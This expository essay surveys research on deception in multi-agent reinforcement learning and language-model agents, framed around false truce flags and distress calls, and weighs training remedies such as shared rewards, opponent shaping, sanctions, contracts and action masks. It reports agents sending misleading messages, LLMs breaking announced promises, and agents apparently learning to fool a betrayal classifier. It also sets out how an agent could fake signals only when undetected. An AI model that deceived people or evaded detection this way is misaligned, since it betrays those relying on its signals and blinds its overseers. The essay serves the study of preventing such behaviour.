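The robots' signals and their responses to signals evolved together. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) held the receivers fixed while the senders learned, which makes their experiment the clearest test of what senders do when receivers can't adapt.

They trained teams of agents on three tasks in a grid. In the coverage task, six agents explored an area full of obstacles, and an agent earned a reward whenever it entered a cell that no agent had visited. Split coverage was the same, except that only cells in the right-hand half earned a reward. In path planning, 16 agents tried to reach their own goals without blocking each other. Each agent saw only its surroundings and exchanged messages, which were lists of numbers, with nearby agents.

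At first every agent trained to maximise the team's total reward. Blumenkamp and Prorok then replaced one agent with a selfish one that trained on its own reward, while the others' policies stayed fixed. Finally, they let the team resume training alongside the selfish agent. The table gives the average reward per agent over 100 episodes.

| Task | Agents | Team before the replacement | Selfish agent silent, team fixed | Selfish agent sends messages, team fixed | Selfish agent sends messages, team re-adapted |
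|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Team | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Team | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Team | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Against a fixed team, sending messages more than doubled the selfish agent's reward in every task. To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to turn them back into maps. The maps decoded from the cooperative agents' messages were accurate, while those from the selfish agent's messages misrepresented what it had seen and where it had been. Its teammates' estimates of which cells were still unvisited then became wrong too.

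Once the team re-adapted, the same agent did worse than when it was silent. In the coverage task, its reward dropped from 103.7 to 32.9, against 45.5 when silent. Scores varied a lot between episodes, especially in path planning, but the three conditions ranked in the same order in all three tasks. A developer who tested the agent only against fixed receivers would see a 128 percent improvement on the coverage task, with no sign that it depended on teammates that could not learn to ignore the agent's messages.

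Re-adaptation did not seem to destroy the team's trust in honest messages. In split coverage, the re-adapted team earned 50.8, far more than the 38.9 earned by a cooperative team trained without messages, so its members were probably still using each other's reports. The evidence is weaker in the coverage task, where the re-adapted team earned slightly less than a team without messages. Honest senders may lose little if receivers can tell a liar's signals from everyone else's, but receivers cannot do this when distress calls are anonymous.

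The selfish agent also had help that real agents might not get. Its training used the links between its network and its teammates' networks to work out how changing a message would change their actions, and which changes would benefit it. An agent that meets strangers would have to find a useful lie by trial and error. But Blumenkamp and Prorok left training the selfish agent and the team together to later work. A sender that kept learning might have responded to the team's distrust with a new lie, as drongos do when they switch alarm calls.

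This happened only when the selfish agent and the team competed for reward. In a version where they had separate areas and did not compete for cells, the agent's messages did not affect anyone's performance.

### When selfish agents learn to talk at all

The cooperative team had already learned to rely on messages when the selfish agent arrived, but selfish agents that begin without a shared language often fail to create one. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had pairs of reinforcement learners divide up peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent was given its own values for the items but not its partner's. They took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal.

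In some versions the agents could see each other's proposals. In others the proposals were hidden, and the agents could send only nonbinding messages, known as cheap talk, made of symbols with no preset meaning.

| Agents trained on | No communication | Symbols only |
|---|---|---|
| Their own reward | 77% | 75% |
| The sum of both rewards | 95% | 99% |

The percentages show how much of the best possible joint reward each pair obtained. Symbols did not help selfish pairs. Their messages were mostly one repeated symbol, and instead of negotiating, the two agents randomly alternated in taking everything. Agents that shared their reward used the same symbols to reach a nearly perfect division. Selfish agents could still negotiate when they saw each other's proposals, which, unlike symbols, had consequences because the other agent could accept them. When selfish agents could use both symbols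 and proposals, they obtained 87 percent.

Selfish pairs can get stuck in the equilibrium where receivers ignore every message. If a receiver started to respond, a selfish sender could learn to exploit it, and the receiver would learn to ignore messages again. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes two properties that researchers measure to test whether agents are communicating. Positive signalling means that messages contain information about the sender, and positive listening means that they change what the receiver does. An honest white flag shown to an army that shoots at every flag is an example of positive signalling without positive listening.

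Cao and colleagues thought the result arose partly because their agents had no memory of earlier games, so they couldn't punish a liar later. They also found that an agent facing a community of more and less selfish partners could negotiate better if able to identify them.

Agents can learn to communicate without completely shared rewards. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) used a game between a sender and a receiver whose interests could overlap to different degrees. Standard learning algorithms produced communication between partly competing agents, in proportion to how far their interests agreed. This resembles Crawford and Sobel's result that senders whose interests differ slightly from the receiver's can be truthful in broad terms. The 2021 paper also separates communication from manipulation, since a message may change what a receiver does without helping the receiver.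 In the negotiation game, communication emerged only if both agents benefited from it.

Selfish learners have trouble inventing a signal that they could then abuse, but in the experiments where deception succeeded, the receivers had a reason to believe the signal before the sender learned to exploit them. The robots had learned that light came from food, and the agents in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment had trained with honest teammates. A new agent that can raise a white flag has the same advantage, because people have spent centuries giving the flag its meaning.

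### Language models that break promises

Language models share a language before they play a game, so they can make believable promises from the first round. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five. In each of ten rounds, every agent privately wrote a plan, publicly announced what it would do and then chose an action. Its instructions were to maximise its outcome, and they included no request to deceive. But they also required it to plan its action and its announcement separately, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

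One of the six games was the diner's dilemma. Five diners split a bill, so each is better off ordering an expensive meal whatever the others order. But each earns only 2 points if all five order expensive meals, compared with 3 if they all order cheap ones.

How often the models broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 did so 96.7 percent of the time in the diner's dilemma but 15.3 percent of the time in a game where everyone's reward depended on whoever made the least effort. Claude's rate ranged from zero to 61.9 percent across the six games, and Llama's from 10.2 to 98.6 percent. In the games where models broke their announcements most often, more than 90 percent of the breaches were already in their private plans.

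Broken promises did not always hurt anyone. When all five diners were Llama models, they usually said they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, so they earned almost 3 points each. Groups of GPT-5.2 models broke their promises about as often in the same game, but they ordered expensive meals and earned 2 points each.

After each round, the agents rated how far they trusted each other, and these ratings became part of their instructions for the next. The models were not retrained, so they could adapt only through this text. Claude's groups broke every promise in the first round of the diner's dilemma, 6 percent in the second, and between 12 and 28 percent after that. GPT-5.2's groups kept breaking at least 90 percent. In another game, where one player had to volunteer to take a loss for everyone's benefit, the share of promises GPT-5.2 broke rose over time from 10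 percent to more than 30.

When Shi and colleagues put one Claude agent among four GPT-5.2 agents, almost 90 percent of first-round promises were false, because agents promised to order cheaply and then did not. By the fourth round every announcement was true, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5. But the agents were now announcing that they would order the expensive meal, so they were no more restrained than before and still earned 2 points each. In a war, this would be like two armies that no longer fake surrenders because neither accepts them.

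Llama scored poorly among the other models because it tended to act on their announcements. A single Llama agent averaged 0.82 points a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37, and only 0.02 among four Claude agents, which averaged 2.62. The gap lasted all ten rounds. Letting Llama announce last, after seeing what the others promised, made its losses worse. It behaved much like a fixed receiver, even though its instructions included a record of who had betrayed it.

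### Excuses, accidents and free riders

Honest players sometimes break a promise by accident. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) simulated this in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each of the two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The program reversed 10 percent of the players' choices at random, so neither player could be sure whether a defection was deliberate. All the players were copies of Gemma 3, a fairly small model from Google, and each game lasted 30 rounds.

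Some copies were told only to maximise their payoff, others to be benevolent, and others to mislead their opponent. The copies told to mislead broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1 percent for the payoff-maximising copies and none for the benevolent ones.

The researchers also measured how much a message revealed about the sender's next action. The sender had two possible actions, so a message could carry at most one bit. Messages from benevolent agents carried about 0.50 bits, those from payoff-maximising agents about 0.49, and those from deceptive agents 0.02. The deceptive agents defected so often that there was less to predict, which explains only part of the gap.

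Honest messages helped players recover from accidents. After both players had defected, the chance that a payoff-maximising agent would cooperate again rose from 9 percent without messages to 22 percent with them. A ship's crew sends a similar message when it radios that its distress alert was a mistake. The deceptive agents used the same kind of message as an excuse, which makes genuine apologies harder to believe.

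In this two-player game, the victim of a broken promise could stop cooperating with the liar. Tirapongprasert and colleagues simulated a population in which more successful types became more common, and deceivers died out if messages were possible.

The result reversed in a four-player game where each player could either harvest apples for itself or clean up pollution so that apples would keep growing. A lone deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 3.76 points a round without messages and 7.13 with them, while each companion's score fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceiver had promised to clean in 43 percent of the rounds in which it harvested. The others responded by cleaning more, because they could not stop without ruining the harvest for everyone. Distress calls resemble this game more than the prisoner's dilemma, because a coastguard that cannot identify a hoaxer cannot refuse to help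 him without also refusing other anonymous callers.

The researchers then looked for signs of lying inside the model. A classifier applied to the deceptive agents' private reasoning could not identify the promises they meant to keep, while one applied to the network's internal activity identified them perfectly. The perfect result is limited evidence because the agents meant to keep only 25 of the 1,261 promises. The classifier was also applied just as the agent was about to state its chosen action, so it may have detected the next word rather than a sign of lying.

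### Lying on request and lying for reward

These deceivers lied because they were instructed to. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) also encouraged deception, by giving some agents an extra reward for creating false beliefs. It trained reinforcement learners in Rescue the General, a game where players do not know each other's roles, and compared agents with and without that reward. Such experiments show what deceptive agents can achieve, but not how often an ordinary reward would make an agent deceptive.

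In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models in social dilemmas, where each agent's own incentives can work against the common good. The models tended to cooperate at first, but standard training made them opportunistic, and they could then exploit even advanced commercial models. Although the study wasn't specifically about false signals, it suggests that the cooperative habits a model picks up from human text may not survive a reward that favours selfishness.

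Models may also mislead without saying anything false. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us, in which a few secret impostors kill other players and try to avoid being voted out. Every player was a copy of Llama 3.2. Of the statements the researchers' classifier labelled deceptive, 91.2 percent were vague or evasive and only 2.2 percent were outright lies. Players were more evasive in games where they voted more people out, but no kind of deception reliably helped anyone win.

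Milkowski and Weninger suggest that models learn to be vague because training penalises open falsehoods more than ambiguity. An old and fairly weak model may also be bad at constructing an alibi. Either way, the finding transfers poorly to protective signals, which were designed to leave no room for vagueness. A white flag is either raised or not, so an agent that prefers evasion might avoid the flag altogether, or might send a vague radio message that leads rescuers to assume an emergency.

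### Alarms, truces and emblems

A few experiments have used signals more like protective ones, but gave the sender no reason to fake them. In *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* (2026), a simulated predator attacked one kind of hiding place, and only one of two partners knew which kind was safe. Some pairs evolved calls that meant danger. In others, the informed agent called from safe cover to guide its partner. In a third group, callers needed to hear their own alarm to keep fleeing. These calls protected the receiver, as a capuchin's alarm does, and the agents were partners, so the experiment is better evidence about how warnings arise than about how they fail.

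In August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published experiments in which several copies of Claude shared an environment. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, reports that three copies received contradictory tasks involving the same server. The agents made peace, but their users still did not get what they wanted. An agent in this position could plausibly gain by offering a truce and then breaking it. To learn whether training produces that behaviour, researchers would have to reward the agents for winning and let them meet again.

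Research on the red cross emblem has concentrated on receivers of the signal. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard image-recognition program detecting the emblem on the tents and lorries of a mobile military hospital. A weapon with such a program could avoid attacking the hospital, but it would presumably also spare an ammunition lorry displaying the emblem, since the program does not check whether the lorry is entitled to use it.

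The 2007 robots remain the closest structural match to the misuse of a protective signal. Emitting light carried no penalty and did not identify the sender, each robot gained by misleading the others, receivers could adapt, and the whole colony ended up worse off than if it had no signal. But the light was not a request for help or restraint, and a robot misled by it lost only feeding time. A closer test would make it dangerous to honour a false signal and include honest senders who depend on being believed.

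## Can training make an agent bear the cost of a spoiled signal?

An agent trained on its own reward has little reason to avoid faking a distress call, because the loss of trust falls mostly on other senders. The robots' blue lights stayed useful when whole colonies competed, which suggests that a different objective can give it one. Developers could add other senders' losses to the reward, teach the agent to anticipate how receivers will react, or score each act by what would happen if everyone did it. They could also train the agent alongside agents that punish false signals or make agreements about them. The evidence for these methods comes from simple games without truce flags or distress calls.

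### Adding other people's losses to the reward

With a shared reward, the agent's score is its own reward plus a weight w times everyone else's. Suppose a false signal gains the agent 5 points and loses other senders 90 in expectation. The signal then changes the agent's score by 5 − 90w, which is negative if the agent values other senders' points more than 1/18 as much as its own (w above about 0.056).

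This low figure is misleading because the 90 points count only if they appear in training. An episode that ends with the battle leaves out the soldiers who will try to surrender next month, so their measured loss is zero and stays zero under any weight. To include that loss, developers would have to simulate later senders, as well as receivers who become distrustful.

The training method must also trace the loss to the false signal. Suppose there are 900 other senders, and each one's score varies by about 10 points between episodes for unrelated reasons. Their total then varies by about 300 points, which can easily hide a loss of 90. The table shows roughly how many times the agent must send the false signal before its average effect exceeds two standard errors.

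| Weight w | Average effect on the agent's score | Noise in one episode | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | −0.4 | 18 | 8,100 |
| 0.1 | −4 | 30 | 225 |
| 1 | −85 | 300 | 50 |

A weight just above the threshold gives the right incentive on average, but the agent may take a very long time to learn from it.

Piche and colleagues play a group of games from the same random starting conditions and compare each result with the average of the others. This could reduce the noise, because differences between the results then come from what the agents did. In a simulated war, developers could run the same month of fighting with and without the false flag and penalize the agent for the difference.

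Outside a simulation, other senders' rewards are often unavailable. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) point out that companies may want to keep their agents' reward functions secret, privacy rules may forbid sharing them, and humans cannot publish a running score of how well they are doing.

Developers must also decide which losses to count. Piche and colleagues describe a version that gives every agent the sum of all rewards (w = 1). A military agent trained that way would count every enemy loss as its own and might refuse to fight. The weight should therefore apply only to losses caused by damaged trust. Even then, an army might count only its own soldiers' losses. If those soldiers bear half of the 90 points, w must exceed 0.11.

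Piche and colleagues warn that selfish agents will exploit any agent that cooperates unconditionally. This is a bigger problem for receivers than for senders. An agent that never fakes a white flag gives up the 5 points it could have gained each time, but one that honours every white flag can be ambushed any number of times.

### Anticipating how receivers will learn

Receivers that adapt can remove the benefit of lying, as the agents in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment did when they learned to discount a selfish teammate's messages. But ordinary training leaves out how the sender's behaviour changes what receivers learn, which is represented by the product (∂J/∂φ)(dφ/dθ) in the earlier formula. Methods that include this effect are called opponent shaping.

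*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early method called LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers in two agents' policies, and V₁ the first agent's expected reward. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent predicts the other agent's next learning step, Δθ₂, and adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the LOLA agent can choose behaviour that teaches the other agent to treat it better.

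Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player loses 1 point a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 points a round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the other player's last move) 81.0 percent of the time, compared with 20.8 percent for ordinary learners.

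These LOLA agents had direct access to each other's policies, which enemies would not have. In another game, players earned a point for any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour hurt that player. LOLA agents chose their own colour about 80 percent of the time when they had access to the other's policy, and about 60 percent when they had to infer it from behaviour. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA also assumes its opponent is an ordinary learner, even when the opponent is trying to shape LOLA's learning too. According to Piche and colleagues, LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters.

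They instead adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent's usual behaviour in the same situation. At step t, the method replaces agent 1's advantage with

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × S

where A₂(t) is the other agent's advantage, S is a discounted sum of agent 1's own past advantages, and β sets the strength of the effect. If agent 1 has been doing well, S is positive and training favours actions that also help agent 2. If it has been doing badly, S is negative and training favours actions that hurt agent 2.

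Piche and colleagues trained language models this way in three two-player games. In one of them, Trust-and-Split, each player has a private rock-paper-scissors hand that determines how much it values some coins. The players exchange messages, then propose how to divide the coins. Across the three games, the method produced higher joint payoffs than ordinary training, and the resulting agents resisted exploitation by greedy agents.

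This kind of reciprocity could be dangerous with a truce flag. Suppose a false flag has an advantage of 5 for the sender and −9 for the receiver, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. After a good run with S = 2, the adjusted advantage is 5 − 8.1 = −3.1, so training discourages the false flag. After a bad run with S = −2, it is 5 + 8.1 = 13.1, so training encourages the false flag more strongly than ordinary training would. An agent that is losing a battle would learn to retaliate with the trick that the law forbids. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for more than two agents, which adds up the other agents' advantages. The sum could then include honest senders, but the agent would still value their welfare only after doing well itself.

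Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, produced cooperation without any special shaping term. Their agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against other learners and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agents had to work out whom they were facing from the other player's moves and adapt within the game.

This adaptability first made them vulnerable to extortion. When a new agent trained against a frozen copy of an adaptive one, it learned to push the copy into cooperating on unfair terms. But when two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. In the full experiment, agents learned to cooperate when they trained against the mixed set of opponents. Agents defected if they trained only against another learner, or if the experimenters identified the opponent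 to them at the start. Variety among the receivers may therefore matter as much as the learning rule, although the evidence comes from a two-player game with two moves.

Opponent shaping can serve whatever goal the shaper has. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) studied both exploitative and cooperative shaping. In a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, the experimenters changed the shaper's payoffs so that it did best when both players cooperated. The shaper then brought about mutual cooperation in every run.

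### Why the agent may learn to hide

An agent that anticipates distrust still has no reason to avoid a false signal that nobody detects. In the earlier example, a recognisable sender gained 5 points from a false signal and lost 49.5 if receivers caught it. If d is the probability that they catch it, faking earns 5 − 49.5d on average, so restraint is better only if d is above about 10 percent.

Suppose the agent can lower d from 100 percent to 5 percent by hiding the evidence. Faking then gains about 2.5 points on average instead of losing 44.5, so it scores better than restraint. The agent might learn to fake a surrender only when no enemy will survive to report it, or to make a false distress call appear to come from another ship. The prisoner's dilemma experiments could not reveal this problem, because each player saw what the other had done.

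Developers could remove the reward for hiding false signals by telling simulated receivers about every one, including those they would have missed. During training, the agent would then lose the receivers' trust whether or not there were witnesses. A capable model might still recognise that real receivers know less, and behave differently with them.

Developers could also train receivers to depend less on messages. In *The Power in Communication*, Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024) penalise a receiver according to how much the worst possible message could harm it. They acknowledge that this may reduce the reward agents can earn.

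With a white flag, the harm would fall on honest senders. In the earlier example, where b = 1 and c = 9, the receiver gains 0.5 points on average by honouring flags if 5 percent are false. The gap between a true and a false flag is 10 points. If the penalty is more than 5 percent of that gap, or 0.5 points, the receiver does better by ignoring every flag, even though it would benefit from honouring them without the penalty.

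### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

Universalization judges an act by what would follow if everyone in the same position did it. A language model can follow this reasoning in words, but developers can also build it into the training objective. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a utility function that does this:

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the agent's payoff when it does x and others do y, π(x, x) is its payoff when everyone does x, and κ is the weight, between 0 and 1, given to π(x, x). With κ = 0 the agent is purely self-interested.

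Suppose a false signal earns 5 points if everyone else is honest and nothing if everyone fakes, while an honest signal earns 1. Among honest senders, the agent values honesty at 1 for any κ and faking at 5(1 − κ), so it prefers honesty if κ is above 0.8.

This is much higher than the weight of 0.056 that a shared reward needed, because universalization counts only the agent's own payoff in an imagined world, while the shared reward counts 90 points of harm to others. Universalization does not require anyone to trace that harm or share their rewards. It also deters faking without receivers having to identify the sender, because when everyone fakes, receivers stop believing anyone.

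Developers could train an agent this way by running it both among ordinary senders and in a world where every sender uses its policy, then weighting the two scores by 1 − κ and κ. Receivers in the second world must adapt to how senders behave. If they kept honouring every signal, universal faking would also earn 5 points, and the agent would not learn restraint even at κ = 1.

The result also depends on what counts as the same act. If the act is "raising a false white flag", universal faking destroys trust and earns nothing. But if it is "raising a false white flag when nobody will survive to report it", false flags may be so rare that receivers keep honouring all white flags. The narrower act would then earn 5 points even when everyone does it, so it would pass the universalization test. A very broad description, such as "deceiving an enemy", might also rule out lawful ruses such as camouflage.

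For a neural network, the natural choice is the whole policy. "Everyone does the same" then means that every sender runs the same network, which avoids arguments about wording. But a network can fake some of its signals and not others. Suppose receivers honour all signals as long as fewer than 10 percent are false. If a share q of signals are false, each signal earns its sender 1 + 4q on average, so even an agent with κ = 1 would do best by faking just under 10 percent of its signals.

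This strategy harms receivers. With b = 1 and c = 9, they gain 1 − 10q from each signal, so they lose nearly all their benefit at the threshold. If the agent had an equal chance of being a sender or a receiver, its average payoff would be [(1 + 4q) + (1 − 10q)]/2 = 1 − 3q, which is highest when nobody fakes. A universalizing objective for protective signals should therefore include the receiver's position as well as the sender's.

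### Teaching agents to punish

A sanction can teach an agent to avoid an act whose harm is delayed by attaching an immediate penalty to it. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2022) tested this with populations of 12 reinforcement learners, eight of which foraged together in each episode. Each berry earned 4 points, but one colour was poisonous, and 100 time steps after eating it an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. Without any rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because too much else happened before it took effect.

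In another condition, eating the poisonous berry gave an agent a mark that the others could see, and they could zap it with a beam. A zap took 35 points from its target. Zapping an unmarked agent also took 20 points from the punisher, while zapping a marked one earned the punisher 15. The agents first learned to leave unmarked agents alone, then to punish marked ones, and finally to avoid the poison. Once they had learned this, the group earned more than groups without rules, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment.

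A third condition added a ban on a harmless berry. For part of training, groups in this condition earned more than groups with only the useful rule. The extra violations gave agents more practice at punishing, so they enforced the useful rule better too. False truce flags may be too rare for agents to learn to enforce the rule against them, and practising on minor rules that are broken more often might help.

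However, the poison mainly harmed the agent that ate it, whereas a false signal mainly harms others. The experiment shows how punishment helps agents learn about delayed harm, but its rule only banned something that was already bad for them. The environment also marked every violator automatically, while real receivers often do not know who sent a false signal.

Vinitsky and colleagues let agents learn for themselves what their group disapproved of. Each agent saw a public record of who had zapped whom and in what situation, and used it to train a classifier to predict whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent received a bonus for zapping when the classifier predicted disapproval and a penalty for zapping when it did not.

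They tested these agents in two games where groups did best if members agreed on what work to do and shared it. In one, agents had to replant berry patches in the same colour, and in the other, concentrate on cleaning up one type of pollution. Groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more on average than groups of ordinary learners. The improvement was smaller when agents learned only from zaps they witnessed, which suggests that a public record of false signals would be useful.

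The agents could also settle on a bad rule. Some groups in the berry game came to enforce planting blue berries, even though every agent preferred red or green. An agent that learned this way from Allied troops in the Pacific might have concluded that the group disapproved of taking prisoners.

When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifier keep learning throughout training, the group's reward rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that successful punishment makes violations rare, so the classifier gets too few examples of them and loses its ability to detect them. Freezing the classifier after an initial period gave better results, but a frozen classifier might miss a new kind of false signal.

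In *Deception in Social Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) reviews methods that let agents reward and punish each other, and warns that agents can also use these methods to manipulate each other. Much of this research assumes that the agents are all alike, but a hostile agent that joined the group could punish honest behaviour until the others learned to stop behaving honestly.

### Who pays to punish?

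Punishing a hoaxer helps everyone who relies on distress calls, but the punisher loses points by doing it. Suppose the punisher loses 20 points and prevents 100 points of future harm, which would have been spread evenly over 50 agents including the punisher. The group gains 80 points overall, but the punisher gets back only 2 of its 20 points and so loses 18. Every agent would therefore prefer that another agent do the punishing.

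Köster and colleagues avoided this problem by having the environment reward agents for punishing violators. Even so, each justified zap reduced the group's total by 20 points, since the target lost 35 and the punisher gained 15. Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents a built-in bonus for punishing, which they excluded when measuring the group's rewards. They note that the effort of enforcing a norm may not always be worthwhile.

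If different companies build the agents, a built-in motive to punish moves the free-rider problem to the companies. A company that leaves the motive out spares its agents the burden of punishing, while they still benefit from the trust that other agents protect. A regulator could require every company to include the motive, or a public body could do the punishing itself, as the Coast Guard does when it uses taxpayers' money to pursue hoaxers.

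### Contracts that change the reward

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents agree beforehand to transfer reward to each other under certain conditions. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the agents accept it. They can still act as they like, but the environment automatically makes the transfers the contract requires.

Their simplest example uses the same prisoner's dilemma as the LOLA experiment, where a lone defector loses nothing and its victim loses 3 points. Under the contract, a defector gives the other player 1.5 points. If only one player defects, both get −1.5. Each player is therefore better off cooperating whatever the other does, because it gets −1 instead of −1.5 if the other cooperates, and −1.5 instead of −2 if the other defects. Both players have reason to sign, since without the contract they would both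 defect and get −2.

The contract also punishes cheats without anyone else having to bear a loss, because what the cheat loses goes to the victim. Similarly, a contract about truce flags could make an army that fakes a truce compensate the army it deceived. As with any fine, the payment would have to be larger if few cheats were caught.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every stable outcome maximises the group's total reward. "Stable" means that no agent could gain by changing its behaviour at any point in the game. The proof assumes that everyone can observe the full state of the game, which is rarely true when agents use protective signals. Contracts cannot penalise a bluff that nobody discovers, though they can penalise an ambush after it happens.

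They also trained agents with contracts in five games, in groups of two, four and eight. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents found good contracts in the simplest games but struggled in harder ones. So they first trained agents to play under randomly chosen contracts, then trained them to propose and accept contracts. In the three more complex games, agents trained this way nearly always did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise the group's reward. The main exception was a two-agent foraging game in which the agents had so much space that they hardly interfered with each other.

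The proof depends on only one agent proposing contracts. That agent can keep the entire gain by offering the others just enough to make signing no worse than refusing. The best outcome is no longer guaranteed if several agents can propose contracts, and two hostile armies are unlikely to let one side write all the terms.

In these games, agents cannot break a contract, because it changes their rewards directly. A developer can do this to its own agents in training, but no one can adjust the rewards of an enemy's agents during a war. The people harmed by a false signal may also not be party to the contract. If two salvage companies' agents agree to pay each other compensation for false maydays, they have no reason to include the losses of a yacht's crew who need help next month.

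### Penalising betrayal directly

A developer could also penalise each betrayal during training, without waiting for other agents to punish it. *A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal* (Pittaras, 2022) presents a game built to test this. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each search for food in their own small world but can see only the other's, so each must rely on the other to say where the food is. If Alice misleads Bob, the food he misses may later appear in her world. But hunger garbles an agent's messages, so a starving Bob gives Alice worse directions.

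Pittaras fixed Bob's behaviour so that he always told the truth and trained Alice on her own reward. She betrayed him more often as training went on, and earned more than he did. Bob's hunger gave her some reason to hold back, but not enough to make her honest.

Pittaras then recorded 500 episodes of Alice's play and trained a classifier to recognise betrayal from features such as hunger, rewards and messages. Its F1 score, averaged over betrayals and honest acts, was 68.35 percent, compared with 49.36 percent for a baseline that guessed from probabilities. For betrayals, the F1 score combines the share of betrayals the classifier finds with the share of the acts it flags that are betrayals.

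When Pittaras used the classifier to penalise betrayal during training, agents reduced their betrayal scores to nearly zero. Pittaras suspects that the agents had learned to fool the classifier, and suggests that its features may not have captured deception well. The results were preliminary, and the paper does not report how often the agents still betrayed Bob.

The simulation could have penalised Alice more reliably by checking each message against the food's actual location and penalising her whenever she pointed to an empty square. Developers who train agents with simulated truce flags could do the same, because their program would track whether the sender had really stopped fighting. They would need a classifier only where the truth was unavailable, such as in records of real use, and that is where an agent could benefit from learning to fool it.

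## Is it enough to forbid the act?

A developer could rule out false signals instead of making them unrewarding, so that the agent cannot send one however much it would gain. This avoids having to estimate how much trust a false signal destroys, but it requires an exact definition of a false signal.

### Masks and shields

An action mask sets a policy's probabilities for forbidden actions to zero and scales up the others so that they still add up to one. Suppose an agent under fire would raise a false white flag with probability 0.6, retreat with probability 0.3 and keep shooting with probability 0.1. With the false flag masked, it retreats with probability 0.75 and shoots with probability 0.25. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) writes the masked policy as

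π(a | s) × S(s, a) / Z

where S(s, a) is 1 if action a is allowed in situation s and 0 if it is not, and Z is the total probability of the allowed actions. If no action is allowed, the agent falls back on a default.

A shield enforces a safety rule by blocking actions that would break it, using a model of how the environment works. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses and another that corrects unsafe choices afterwards. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that builds the model automatically for small grid worlds, then masks unsafe actions at every step of training.

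A shield has to allow protective signals in some situations, because an agent that can never raise a white flag can never surrender. The shield can look up whether a vehicle is entitled to display a red cross. A white flag is harder to check, because whether it is honest depends on what the agent does next. But a shield can keep track of earlier steps, so it could allow the flag and then remove "shoot" from the agent's options while the flag is up. This would prevent an ambush under the flag, but not the use of a flag only to gain time.

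A masked action never earns a reward, so the agent does not learn to use it, but it does not learn to avoid it either. If somebody later removes the mask, the agent may be about as likely to try a false flag as it was before training.

### Putting a price on violations

Constrained reinforcement learning leaves the forbidden action available but limits how often the agent may use it. If J_R(π) is the expected reward of policy π, J_C(π) its expected number of violations per episode and d the limit, the problem is to

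maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The usual approach turns the limit into a price, λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The agent now loses λ points for each violation. Training raises λ when the violation rate is above the limit d and lowers it when the rate is below d, so developers do not have to guess the right penalty.

The agent still gains by faking a signal whenever the benefit exceeds the penalty. Suppose there are 20 equally common kinds of battle, and the limit d is 0.05. Faking a surrender gains the agent 20 points in the one kind where it is surrounded and 5 points in each of the others. With any penalty between 5 and 20 points, the agent does best to fake a surrender every time it is surrounded and never otherwise. It meets the limit, because it fakes in exactly 5 percent of battles. But troops who surround it see a fake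 surrender every time, so they have good reason to stop accepting surrenders.

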